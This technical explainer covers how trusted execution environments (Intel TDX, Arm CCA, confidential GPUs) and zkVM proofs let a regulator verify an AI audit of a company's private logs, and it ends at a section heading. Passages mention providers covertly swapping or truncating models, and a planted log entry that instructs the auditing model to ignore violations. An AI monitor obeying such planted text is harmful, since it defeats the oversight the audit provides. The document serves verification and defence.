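# Trusted execution environments and zkVM proofs for AI analysis: what must still be trusted after hardware attestation

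## What does it take to check an AI analysis that someone else ran?

Confidential computing lets people run a program on someone else's computer without the computer's owner being able to read the data or secretly change the program. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware feature that isolates a workload from the machine's operator and can report what the machine loaded into it. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) addresses part of the same problem with mathematics. It runs an ordinary program and produces a short proof that the program gave the stated output. Developers have begun to apply both techniques to AI, where one organisation often owns the model, another the data and a third the hardware.

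Suppose a company sells an AI service and keeps confidential logs of what its customers do with it. A regulator has trained a language model to check whether the logs show a use that the law prohibits. The model would read the logs on a cloud firm's server, and the analysis would produce a single yes-or-no verdict. The AI analysis pipeline is everything that turns the logs into that verdict, including the filtering, the prompt, the model and the post-processing.

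The company does not want to hand over its logs because they contain its customers' private prompts and some of its own trade secrets. It would accept the regulator learning only the verdict and the cloud firm learning nothing. The regulator wants to keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) secret, because a company with a copy could test its logs against the model and edit them until they passed. Above all, the regulator needs a verdict that nobody has altered, and it has some reason to worry because the company is also the cloud firm's paying customer. The cloud firm wants to be able to show that it could not have read the logs or the weights, so that nobody can blame it for a leak.

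These roles are standard in the field. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design guide, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), distinguishes a data owner, a model owner and a service provider, and aims for a system in which neither owner has to trust the other two parties. In ordinary auditing, as Rowstron observes in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), the audited party either discloses everything or makes an assertion that outsiders have to accept. Rowstron proposes an alternative close to the regulator's case, in which a language model inside a TEE reads the private files and may answer an outsider's questions only with true, false, unsure or error. Each answer leaks at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits per session, too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key. The prototype only emulated the TEE, so its results test the auditing but not the hardware. *Attestable Audits*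 (2025) had earlier proposed TEEs for AI safety benchmarks, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adapts them to decisions about public grants.

### Confidentiality, integrity and correctness

Confidentiality holds if nobody learns more about the logs and the weights than the parties agreed to reveal. Integrity holds if the reported verdict came from running the agreed pipeline on the agreed logs with the agreed weights. Correctness holds if the verdict is true. Each property can fail while the other two hold.

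Even if exactly the right model reads the logs and its verdict is sound, an employee of the cloud firm could copy the logs and the company secrets in them. To look for such leaks, HD Moore planted canary tokens, fake secrets that reveal a theft when first used, in two million prompts to AI providers. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported three provider breaches, stolen prompts and cases where a setting that forbids data retention had no effect. One of the three providers was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), the hardware didn't protect the breached server because it was running in a developer bypass mode.

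An analysis can be compromised even if no data leaks. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving what commercial AI services run, lists ways a provider could cut costs: using a smaller model when traffic is heavy, rounding weights to fewer bits, skipping layers, truncating the context window, or reusing a cached answer to a similar earlier request. If the provider does this to only a small share of requests, the client cannot detect any of these changes from the text. Truncation is probably the most serious risk for the regulator, because the model would then return a confident "no" about log entries it never received. Parties other than the provider can also interfere. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that substitute a model to save money and attackers who tamper with the output on its way to the user.

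An attested analysis can still be wrong, as Rowstron's experiments illustrate. The auditing model assessed whether each of 21 codebases looked complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. When Rowstron reran the audit with the wrong research paper attached to each codebase, which should have made no difference to these questions, 18 of the 63 answers changed. Most of them looked borderline, but a flawless attestation could have accompanied either answer. The data owner can also manipulate the result, for example by planting a log entry that tells the model to ignore violations. Rowstron thinks it infeasible to keep such text from the model without spoiling the audit, and relies instead on a signed record that would expose the planted text afterwards. The data owner could also leave out the incriminating logs.

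A TEE supports confidentiality and integrity, while a zkVM proof mainly supports integrity. Neither shows that the analysis is correct, though both can rule out some causes of error.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256, a common choice). Anyone with the file can recompute the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that produce the same string. The regulator can therefore publish the hash of its weights, keep the weights secret, and later hold everyone to that exact version.

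A digital signature shows that a message was signed with a particular private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The checker also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement from a better-known party that a key belongs to a particular holder. That party's key may need a certificate too, and so on up a chain that ends at the root of trust, a key the checker accepts without further evidence. For a TEE, the chain runs from a key specific to one processor up to the processor's maker. Without this chain, as Gloria Z notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), a checker learns only that some key signed the hash.

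Cloud servers usually run a customer's program inside a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A layer of software called the hypervisor divides the server into these virtual machines and manages their memory. The hypervisor can ordinarily read that memory too, so an administrator at the cloud firm could use it to read the logs. In a TEE, the processor blocks outside access to the workload's memory and usually encrypts it with keys that no software can reach. The host, meaning the hypervisor and the rest of the operator's software outside the TEE, still schedules the workload and can see which parts of memory it touches, but not their contents.

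The cloud firm might claim to have used a TEE when it has not. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Mike Bursell, who heads the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, argues that the customer wanted protection because it did not trust the operator, so it can hardly accept the operator's word that the protection is on. Attestation gives the customer a report from the hardware instead. As the workload starts, the hardware or its firmware takes a hash of the software that loads, called a measurement. The hardware then signs the measurements with a key whose certificates lead back to the hardware's maker.

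In outline, the cloud firm would start the pipeline inside a TEE. The regulator would send a fresh random number, which the signed report has to contain so that the cloud firm cannot pass off an old report as a new one. The regulator would then follow the certificates up to the processor's maker and compare the measurements in the report with those of the software it expects. The company would make the same comparison, since a program inside a TEE can still send the logs out over the network. The two would release the keys that decrypt the logs and the weights only after these checks succeed.

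A matching measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. Gloria Z points out that the same check would pass for a program whose code guarantees that the provider keeps all of a user's personal data. Somebody still has to read the source code and confirm that the measured program comes from it.

### Succinct proofs

*Sable* (2026), which presents a proof system for language models, names four kinds of evidence that a server ran the promised model: trusted hardware, re-execution by other parties, statistical fingerprints of the computation, and cryptographic proof. Re-execution would mean giving the logs and the weights to yet another party. Fingerprints give statistical evidence, which a careful cheat may be able to stay under. A proof avoids both difficulties. The server first publishes a commitment to its weights *W*, which fixes them without revealing them,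 much as a hash does. It then proves that

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *y* is the output, *x* the prompt, *r* a random seed that the server did not choose, and *F* an exactly specified computation. In the regulator's case *y* is the verdict and *x* contains the logs, which would also have to stay hidden behind a commitment. The private data that the prover needs in order to make the proof is the witness.

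A succinct proof is short and quick to check compared with the computation it covers. Its value depends on soundness, which means that nobody can obtain an accepted proof of a false statement, except with negligible probability. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the statement. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the attraction is that the guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions rather than on a chip vendor, and that anyone can check it. But the guarantee covers only the relation that somebody encoded, so if that relation leaves out the model or the input, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

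Proving that a model's output was computed correctly takes far more computation than running the model. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, can prove inference on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, as Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The overhead of generating proofs was about 72 times per GPU compared with ordinary inference, and 94 times under the heaviest load. FlashProve is built specifically for language models, whereas a zkVM accepts ordinary programs, including the filtering and post-processing around a model.

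Whoever makes the proof must hold the witness, which includes the company's logs. If the cloud firm makes the proof, the proof hides the logs from the regulator, but the cloud firm can read them all unless it generates the proof inside a TEE.

### From SGX to confidential virtual machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an early TEE, protects a single application in a region of memory called an enclave. The enclave can be small, and a small program is easier to inspect. But early SGX had tight memory limits and, as Gloria Z recounts, developers had to write software specially for it. These constraints make it a poor fit for large language models. At eight bits per parameter, the weights of Llama 4 Maverick alone take up about 400 GB, and the software that serves such a model is designed to run on a complete operating system with several GPUs.

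Chip designers responded with the confidential VM, a whole virtual machine protected by a TEE. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Existing software runs inside one with little or no rewriting. The GPU is a separate device with its own memory, so the protection must cover it too. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode for this purpose, with its own chain of certificates and an encrypted link to the processor. Microsoft already runs a language-model service inside TDX virtual machines and publishes a policy that lists the approved models, runtimes and system prompts, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*. Miller reports that OpenAI was testing private inference in November 2026.

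The move from SGX to confidential VMs enlarged the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. With SGX, the software in the TCB was mostly one application. A confidential VM adds an operating-system kernel, drivers and libraries, and a serious flaw in any of them may let an attacker bypass the protection from inside the VM. In November 2026 an attacker ran malicious code at NEAR AI, another TEE-based provider, through a weakness in the model-serving software inside the TEE. According to Miller, the TEE itself worked as intended.

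Two cryptographic methods could keep the logs secret without special hardware, but few people use either for large models. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but it is slow. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model took 366 seconds on an H100 to process a 128-token input. Multi-party computation splits the data among several computers that must keep exchanging messages. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) projects 18 to 58 GB of traffic for each token a 70-billion-parameter model generates.

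Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems of both kinds and found that the largest model run under full cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters, a record unchanged since 2024. They expect a slowdown of three to five orders of magnitude at 70 billion parameters. For TEEs, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks with an overhead below 7 per cent. Most of the cryptographic systems also require the regulator to trust the server to follow the protocol. Fan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and their system leaves the model's weights unprotected. It would prevent a cloud firm that follows the protocol from reading the logs, but it would not protect against a firm that breaks the protocol.

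That leaves TEEs, with proofs for the parts of the pipeline where someone will pay for them. Suppose the regulator uses both and every check passes. The signature is valid, the certificates lead back to the processor's maker, the measurements match software that an expert has read, and the proof verifies. The regulator must still trust that the maker guarded its keys and that the expert read the software carefully, along with much else. Gloria Z concludes that such a system only shifts trust to the vendors unless outsiders can audit the hardware.

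## How do Intel TDX and Arm CCA protect a workload, and what do they sign?

Intel and Arm both put trusted firmware between the hypervisor and the confidential virtual machine (VM). The hypervisor still schedules the VM and allocates its memory, but it has to call the firmware to do either, and the firmware rejects calls that would expose the VM's contents.

### Inside an Intel trust domain

Intel calls a confidential VM a trust domain. The trusted firmware is the TDX module, a program that Intel writes and signs. A loader, also signed by Intel, checks the module's signature, copies the module into a reserved range of memory and records its hash and version. The module then runs in a special processor mode that other software can enter only through fixed entry points, which Intel (2026) sets out in the module's base specification. The hypervisor calls the module with the SEAMCALL instruction,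 and the trust domain calls it with TDCALL. Whenever the trust domain stops running, the module saves and clears the processor's registers before the hypervisor regains control, so no log data remains in them.

A virtual machine has its own memory addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using page tables. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor writes these tables, so it can map any customer's memory into its own. In TDX, one bit of each address marks it as private or shared. The hypervisor's tables still translate the shared addresses, which the trust domain uses to exchange data with disks and network cards. The processor translates private addresses using separate secure page tables that only the TDX module can write.

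The hypervisor calls the module to give the trust domain another page of memory. The module keeps a record of who owns every physical page and maps the new page only if it is free. The trust domain must then accept the page before using it. Without that step, the hypervisor could remove a page that held part of the logs and put a blank one at the same address.

The memory controller also encrypts private memory with AES, a standard cipher, using a separate random key that the hardware generates for each trust domain. Someone who reads the memory chips directly therefore gets ciphertext. However, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and attackers can use this pattern.

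Encryption doesn't prevent tampering, since overwritten ciphertext simply decrypts to garbage that the program might then act on. TDX has two integrity modes to detect this:

- **Logical integrity** stores one extra bit with each 64-byte line of memory to mark it as belonging to a trust domain. If the hypervisor overwrites the line, the bit changes, and the processor raises an error when the trust domain next reads it. If the hypervisor tries to read the line, it gets zeros and not the ciphertext.
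- **Cryptographic integrity** adds a 28-bit keyed checksum to each line. A random change to the memory chips would have about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing.

Neither mode guarantees freshness, which means that a read returns the latest data written to memory. An attacker with physical access can record a memory line and its checksum and restore both later, and the old copy will pass the integrity check.

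### From the launch measurement to Intel's root key

While the hypervisor builds a trust domain, the TDX module hashes the initial pages and their addresses into a running SHA-384 value. The module fixes this value, called MRTD, before the trust domain first runs. MRTD usually covers only the virtual firmware, a small program that boots the rest of the machine. The kernel and the applications load afterwards, so their hashes go into four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. Software cannot write a chosen value into these registers. It can only extend them:

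RTMR<sub>new</sub> = SHA-384(RTMR<sub>old</sub> ‖ *d*)

where *d* is the hash of the component about to load and ‖ joins two strings. Because each value depends on all the earlier ones, a malicious kernel can't erase the record of its own loading. By convention RTMR0 covers the virtual hardware configuration, RTMR1 the kernel, and RTMR2 the kernel's settings and initial file system, while RTMR3 is free for applications.

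This works only if each component measures the next one before starting it. The regulator's weights may take up hundreds of gigabytes, and TDX does not measure them automatically. The pipeline's developers have to write code that hashes the weights as they load and either extends RTMR3 with the result or stops if the hash differs from a value in the measured program. They have to do the same for the logs. Without this code, the attestation covers the program but not the model or the data it read.

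To get an attestation, the trust domain gives the module 64 bytes it chooses, called the report data. The processor puts these into a report along with MRTD, the RTMRs, the trust domain's attributes (including whether debugging is on) and the TDX module's hash and version. It then adds a checksum made with a key that never leaves the processor. Because the regulator cannot check the checksum without that key, another program has to turn the report into a signed quote.

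That program is the quoting enclave, which Intel wrote and which runs on the same server under SGX, Intel's older TEE. It checks the report and signs it with an attestation key that it generated. Another Intel enclave certifies the attestation key with a provisioning key, which it derives from the processor's firmware version and a secret specific to that processor. Intel issues a certificate for the provisioning key, and an intermediate Intel authority links that certificate to Intel's root key. TDX therefore depends on SGX for its signatures, and an attacker who extracts an attestation key from the quoting enclave can sign quotes for trust domains that never existed.

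Other features in Intel's specification complicate the regulator's job. The operator can update the TDX module while trust domains are running, so the report format includes both the module version at launch and the current one. A trust domain can also migrate to another machine if its attributes allow it. Partitioning lets a privileged layer inside the trust domain run other virtual machines beneath it. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, that layer is Microsoft's code, so MRTD measures that code, and the customer's kernel appears in the records of a virtual security chip that the layer provides. A regulator therefore can't use MRTD to identify its own software there.

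### Arm's four worlds

Arm processors have long had TrustZone, which divides a machine into a Normal world and a Secure world. The Secure world typically belongs to the platform vendor and cannot accommodate many cloud customers who distrust both one another and the host (Mordaunt, 2026, *Confidential Computing on Arm*). Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds a Realm world for confidential VMs, which Arm calls realms, and a Root world for the most privileged firmware. The Monitor, a small program in the Root world, switches the processor between worlds.

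Every page-sized block of physical memory, or granule, belongs to one of the four worlds. A granule protection table records which one, and only the Monitor can change the table. After the processor translates an address, it looks up the granule and blocks the access if the current world lacks permission. The hypervisor can still write anything into its own page tables, but trying to read a realm's private memory through them causes a fault before any data leaves the memory system.

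To start a realm, the hypervisor gives up some granules, and the Monitor moves them from the Normal world to the Realm world. When the realm shuts down, the firmware wipes them before the hypervisor reclaims them. Software in the Realm world can read Normal-world memory, so a realm can set up a shared buffer for its network traffic without opening the rest of its memory to the host.

This check separates the worlds but not one realm from another, because all realms are in the Realm world. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM) keeps realms apart by controlling their page tables, so its role is much like the TDX module's. According to Arm's *Protecting AI with Confidential Computing*, the RMM does not control which realm runs or how much memory it gets. With CCA, as with TDX, the cloud firm could therefore stop the regulator's audit at any time or deny it processor time, but could not read or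 change it.

Arm's security model calls for encryption of realm memory, and an extension called Memory Encryption Contexts lets a chip use a different key for each realm. Arm added this extension and the one for attaching devices to its introductory CCA guide in May 2023, a year after the first version, according to the guide's revision history (Arm, 2025). The 2025 edition added planes, which divide a realm into layers somewhat as partitioning divides a trust domain. Arm lets chip designers decide whether to add a cryptographic integrity check, so knowing that a chip supports CCA isn't enough to tell what happens if someone tampers with the memory modules.

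### The realm token and the platform token

A CCA attestation has two signed parts. One of them, the realm token, describes the confidential VM. It contains the Realm Initial Measurement, which corresponds to MRTD, and four extensible measurements that work like the RTMRs. It also contains a 64-byte challenge, which the realm supplies as a trust domain supplies its report data, and the public key that verifies the token's signature. The RMM holds the matching private key.

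The platform token identifies the chip and lists the hashes and versions of the Monitor, the RMM and other firmware. It also gives the chip's lifecycle state, which shows whether the chip is in normal secured operation or open to debugging. A key belonging to the chip's hardware root of trust signs the token.

The platform token contains a hash of the realm token's public key, which lets a checker confirm that the two tokens belong together. A matching hash shows that the hardware has endorsed the key that signed the realm's measurements. Without this check, a cheat could pair a platform token from a well-maintained server with a realm token from a compromised one.

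Arm signs neither part. It licenses designs to other companies, and whoever makes the chip must also provision and certify its keys. Microsoft designed the Cobalt 200, one of the first processors with CCA, for its own cloud. A customer who ran a realm there to avoid trusting Microsoft as the operator would presumably still have to trust Microsoft as the chip maker.

| | Intel TDX | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|
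| Isolation from the host | Secure page tables, page ownership records and reserved encryption keys | Granule protection check on every access to physical memory |
| Isolation between confidential VMs | TDX module's page tables and a separate key for each VM | RMM's page tables, with separate keys where the chip supports them |
| Trusted firmware | TDX module and its loader, processor microcode, SGX enclaves for signing | Monitor, RMM and the chip maker's boot firmware |
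| Size and openness of that firmware | 221-page base specification; Intel publishes the module's source | Monitor kept small by design; open reference code for Monitor and RMM |
| Memory integrity | Logical, or cryptographic with a 28-bit checksum; no freshness | Depends on the chip |
| Measurements | MRTD and four RTMRs | Initial measurement and four extensible ones |
| Signed evidence | One quote | Realm token bound to a platform token |
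| Whose certificates | Intel's | The chip maker's |

A bug in the firmware can defeat the isolation. Researchers have formally verified an early prototype of the CCA firmware, but this does not verify the version a cloud provider installs.

### Can customers start a realm?

Production servers now use a chip that implements CCA. Papers on CCA often say that no chip supports it and that their experiments therefore ran on a software model of the processor, which was true when CCA was new. *Announcing Cobalt 200* (Bilgin and Stemen, 2025) reported that Microsoft's Cobalt 200 processor implements CCA and that the first production servers with it were already running. In November 2026, *Ignite 2026* (Kishan, 2026) reported that Cobalt 200 virtual machines were generally available in 14 Azure regions, with 23 planned by the end of the year.

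But an ordinary virtual machine on a CCA chip is not a realm. Microsoft's preview announcement in June 2026 listed five families of Cobalt 200 virtual machines and described none of them as confidential. It advertised memory encryption by default, which protects against someone who reads the memory chips, but the memory controller still decrypts data for the hypervisor. Microsoft's undated list of Azure confidential computing products includes confidential VMs based on AMD and Intel processors but none based on Arm. Microsoft could be offering realms privately, or could have added them since, but customers can't order one from the public catalogue.

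NVIDIA's Vera processor is the other candidate. *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026) reports that Oracle's cloud has offered it without an attached GPU since October 2026. Early in the year, a request to the developers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, proposed 50 patches that the hypervisor still needed to create and manage realms on Vera. The request left testing to NVIDIA's own CCA team because the tests required specialised hardware and firmware. In July, Mordaunt said Arm was still working to get the hypervisor support into the main version of Linux.

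Microsoft also has a technology preview of confidential computing on Vera. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) describes it as "confidential bare metal", in which one customer takes over the physical server and installs its own host operating system. The hardware protects the server's contents from Microsoft, but everyone has to trust the customer's host kernel, which would be outside the trusted computing base in a realm.

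So customers can rent CCA chips, but they probably cannot yet start realms on them in the large public clouds. If the regulator wants to run its audit in December 2026, TDX is the practical choice of the two because Azure already sells TDX virtual machines.

### Bringing the GPU inside

To use a GPU for the regulator's model, the cloud firm must switch the GPU into confidential mode, which blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory, and assign it to the confidential VM. The driver inside the VM then sets up an encrypted session with the GPU and requests a signed report of the GPU's firmware and configuration.

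NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the signing key is fused into the GPU during manufacture and never exposed to software or the host. A verifier follows the certificate chain back to NVIDIA and compares the measurements in the attestation report with known-good values. On its own, the report shows only that a genuine GPU somewhere is in the right state. The regulator also needs to know that the GPU is connected to its own trust domain.

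The encrypted session supplies part of that link, because the VM can check that the GPU at the other end holds the key that signed the report. The regulator can't see the session from outside the VM, but it can rely on the VM's software to make this check if the measurements in the CPU quote cover that software. The software can also put a hash of the GPU's report into the CPU quote's report data, so one signature covers both. NVIDIA runs a verification service that accepts the CPU and GPU evidence as a bundle. A regulator that uses this service instead of checking the evidence itself also has to trust the service's answer.

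In the most common arrangement with TDX, the GPU cannot read the VM's private memory directly. Instead, the VM encrypts data and copies it to a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it from there. Results come back the same way. NVIDIA's release notes describe this method for Intel and AMD servers. A very large model may need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. On the HGX B200 and B300 systems, up to eight GPUs can encrypt this traffic too.

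A newer standard, TDISP, lets a device read and write a confidential VM's private memory directly instead of going through shared memory. The VM must first check the device's attestation and accept it, and encryption protects the link between them. Mordaunt describes how this works in CCA. Granule protection checks apply to devices as well as processors, and every device starts outside all realms. Once a realm accepts a device, the RMM takes it through the TDISP steps and gives it access to the realm's memory. A security manager inside the device monitors its configuration. An improper change puts the device into an error state, which it can leave only through a reset that wipes its confidential data.

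The Intel version has only recently been demonstrated in the cloud. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* (2026) reports a network device running at up to 400 gigabits per second with a sixth-generation Xeon processor. The system ties the device's configuration and access rights to the VM's launch measurement. This demonstrates the mechanism on a network device rather than a GPU, so it doesn't show what the mechanism would do for model inference.

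Microsoft's Vera preview uses one node with four GPUs to show how the evidence can be combined when both the CPU and the GPUs come from NVIDIA. A platform token carries the firmware measurements, a tenant token carries the host kernel measurements, and each GPU supplies its own report. A small verifier checks the signatures and challenges, confirms that the two tokens belong together, compares the GPU measurements with NVIDIA's values, and checks that all four GPUs are in confidential mode. All the signatures chain to an NVIDIA root certificate. The regulator would have to trust fewer companies than with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, but everything would depend on NVIDIA.

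The demonstration runs its verifier locally and covers a single node, although NVIDIA describes a protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. In November 2026, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* (Salvator, 2026) still described protection for whole racks as work the two companies were doing together.

### What the protection costs

NVIDIA measured the overhead of confidential computing on an HGX B300 system with TDX, using Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. It ran the same software with confidential computing on and off, sent between 4 and 256 requests at once, and asked for 1,024 tokens of output each time. The protection cut throughput by 2.0 to 7.5 per cent with prompts of 1,024 tokens, and by 1.0 to 3.6 per cent with prompts of 8,192 tokens.

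Confidential computing delivered more than 92 per cent of normal performance in all 14 settings, but reached NVIDIA's headline figure of 98 per cent in only 2. The loss comes partly from encrypting traffic between CPU and GPU, and partly from a small delay each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work. NVIDIA reduced both effects by changing the model-serving software, for example by moving some copying off the critical path, so an operator with older software might lose more. The baseline was also a virtual machine, so the figures leave out any performance lost by using one.

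The regulator's model would read a great many log entries and then produce a single word, so it would spend most of its time processing the input. The best measure of that time is the delay before the first output token. NVIDIA lists this delay among the metrics it collected, but its results table gives only throughput and the time per output token. The figures for long prompts are encouraging, and nothing in them suggests a slowdown anywhere near that of homomorphic encryption or a full proof. However, they don't establish the overhead for an audit with a long input and a one-word output.

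### The regulator's checks

Suppose that the pipeline runs in a trust domain, which has just generated a new key pair in its private memory. The trust domain sets

report data = SHA-512(*n* ‖ *pk*)

where *n* is a random number, or nonce, that the regulator has sent and *pk* is the new public key. SHA-512 produces exactly the 64 bytes that the report data field holds. The regulator then works through the following steps.

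1. **Nonce.** The regulator recomputes the hash with the nonce it sent and compares it with the report data. This rules out an old quote, for example one that the cloud firm saved before it changed the software.

2. **Signature chain.** The regulator checks the signature on the quote, the certification of the attestation key, and each certificate up to Intel's root key. It should already have the root key from a source other than the cloud firm, and it should check Intel's lists of revoked certificates. This rules out a quote that the cloud firm made up with its own keys, or one from a software imitation of TDX. For a realm, the regulator would check both tokens and the hash that binds them.

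3. **Firmware version.** Intel publishes signed lists that show which versions of the processor firmware, the TDX module and the quoting enclave are up to date. By comparing the quote with these lists, the regulator rules out a server with known flaws that Intel has already fixed. The operator can't simply claim a newer version, since the provisioning key depends on the firmware that is running. The regulator does have to choose a policy, because a rule that rejects every outdated server may leave it with no server to use in the weeks after Intel releases a fix.

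4. **Measurements.** The regulator compares MRTD and the RTMRs with the values it expects. This rules out a changed kernel, a different prompt or a pipeline that sends the logs elsewhere, as long as the measured files include all of these. The regulator can get the expected values by building the software from source, but only if the build gives the same result every time. RTMR0 also varies with the virtual hardware, such as the amount of memory. Verifiers therefore usually take a log of everything the VM measured, recompute the registers from it, and then judge the entries one by one.

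5. **Debug flag.** If the operator creates a trust domain with debugging on, the host can use the TDX module to read and change its private memory. The processor will still issue a genuine quote with the right software measurements, so the regulator has to check the attributes separately. It should look at the migration attribute at the same time. With CCA, it would look at the lifecycle state in the platform token.

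6. **Key binding.** The hash from the first step also covers *pk*, so the regulator knows which public key the trust domain generated. It encrypts the key to its weights with *pk*, and only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. This stops the cloud firm from forwarding a genuine quote while substituting a public key of its own. It can't reveal where the machine is, or whether somebody has opened it up.

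The company makes the same checks, and both parties also need the GPU's evidence, with its own nonce, certificates, firmware version and confidential-mode setting.

NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, when the workload starts, so it adds no delay to individual requests. The quote describes the software that loaded, so it would look the same if an attacker took over that software an hour later. The regulator can ask for a new quote with each verdict, but the new quote will reveal a later change only if something in the VM measures that change.

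## What does a zkVM prove, and how much of an AI analysis can it cover?

A zkVM proof shows that a program ran correctly from the first instruction to the last, while an attestation identifies only the software that a machine loaded. The proof can be trusted even if an attacker controlled the machine that made it, because a tampered run doesn't satisfy the equations that the verifier checks. The prover has to account for every instruction, which is practical for some parts of the regulator's pipeline but takes far too much computation for others.

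### From a program to a proof

A developer writes the guest program (the program whose execution the zkVM will prove) in an ordinary language such as Rust. A compiler turns it into instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design. Baird's *SP1 and zkVMs* explains that SP1, a zkVM from the company Succinct, then executes the program instruction by instruction and generates a proof that each step was correct. The proof requires an execution trace, a table of the instructions and the values they read and wrote.

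The prover must show that every row of the table follows the rules of RISC-V. According to a project description on Reservoir, a directory of software for the proof language Lean, SP1 encodes each instruction as rows in a family of "chips", one for each operation, such as addition or comparison. Leaving overflow aside, an addition row with inputs *a* and *b* and result *c* must satisfy *c* − *a* − *b* = 0. Other equations ensure that the program moves to the correct next instruction and that a read from memory returns the value last written there.

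Checking every row would take the verifier about as long as running the program. Provers avoid this by turning the columns of the table into polynomials. Take a trace with three additions, in arithmetic modulo 101, where the numbers return to 0 after 100. The prover labels the rows 0, 1 and 2 and finds polynomials *a*(*x*), *b*(*x*) and *c*(*x*) that match the columns at those points. If all three additions are correct, then

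*e*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) − *a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*)

is zero at 0, 1 and 2, which makes it a multiple of *z*(*x*) = *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). The prover supplies a polynomial *q*(*x*) and claims that *e*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)*z*(*x*).

Now suppose a cheat claims that 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 5. The error in the last row makes *e*(*x*) = *x*(*x* − 1)/2. No *q*(*x*) makes the two sides equal everywhere, because at *x* = 2 the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. If the cheat tries *q*(*x*) = 1, the two sides agree only at 0, 1 and 53, so a verifier who tests one random point out of the 101 will catch the cheat 98 times out of 101.

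This is a case of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. If an identity of degree *d* is false, a random point from a field *F* satisfies it with probability at most *d*/|*F*|, because a non-zero polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots. (A field is a number system, such as the integers modulo a prime, that allows division by anything except zero.) In the example the bound is 3/101, or about 3 per cent.

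Real traces have millions of rows and need a much larger field. The language-model prover *Sable* does most of its arithmetic modulo a prime close to 2<sup>31</sup>. For a polynomial of degree 2<sup>24</sup>, a false claim could pass a random test in that field as often as 1 time in 127. *Sable* draws its random points from an extension of the field with about 2<sup>124</sup> elements, which would lower the bound for the same degree to about 2<sup>−100</sup>.

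A cheating prover must also fix the polynomials before learning the test point. The prover evaluates each polynomial at extra points, hashes the values into a tree and publishes the root hash. It then derives the test point from that hash, so changing any value also changes the point. The verifier requests a sample of the hashed values to check that they come from polynomials of low degree.

A long run produces a trace too big to prove at once, so the prover cuts it into segments and proves each one. It then applies recursion, proving that the verifier accepted the earlier proofs, and repeats this step until a single proof remains. SP1 then converts the result into a much smaller form. *Sable* has no recursive layer yet, and its proof for a 4,096-token sequence is 134.8 MiB and takes 18.8 seconds to check on one processor core.

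### What the regulator learns from a valid proof

Suppose the company has published *h*, a hash of its logs together with a random string. The regulator's guest program *P* reads the logs and the string, recomputes the hash, analyses the logs, and outputs both the hash and a result *y*. A valid proof tells the regulator that

there is some input *w* for which *P*(*w*) = (*h*, *y*).

Because *h* fixes the logs, *w* must contain the ones the company committed to. The random string, or salt, stops outsiders from working out the contents of a short or predictable log by hashing guesses until one matches *h*.

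A short verification key identifies *P*. The zkVM's tools derive the key from the compiled program, and any change to the program changes the key. The regulator can rebuild the program from its source code and check that the key matches, much as it would check a measurement in a quote.

The guest program has no operating system, files or network connection, so a separate program outside the zkVM must supply the logs. The proof doesn't cover what that outside program does. Baird's example is a guest program that checks account data against an Ethereum block hash. The guest program can't verify that the block hash is genuine, so it has to output the hash for somebody else to compare with the real chain. Likewise, if *P* did not output *h*, the company could run the analysis on invented logs and get a valid proof of a clean result.

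A proof also stays valid indefinitely. The regulator can tie it to a particular audit by having *P* read a nonce and include it in the output. *P* can reject malformed logs by stopping with an error, and then no valid proof of a verdict exists. The regulator would then need a rule for missing proofs, because otherwise a company that expected a bad verdict could avoid it by submitting malformed logs.

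### Succinct proofs that are not private

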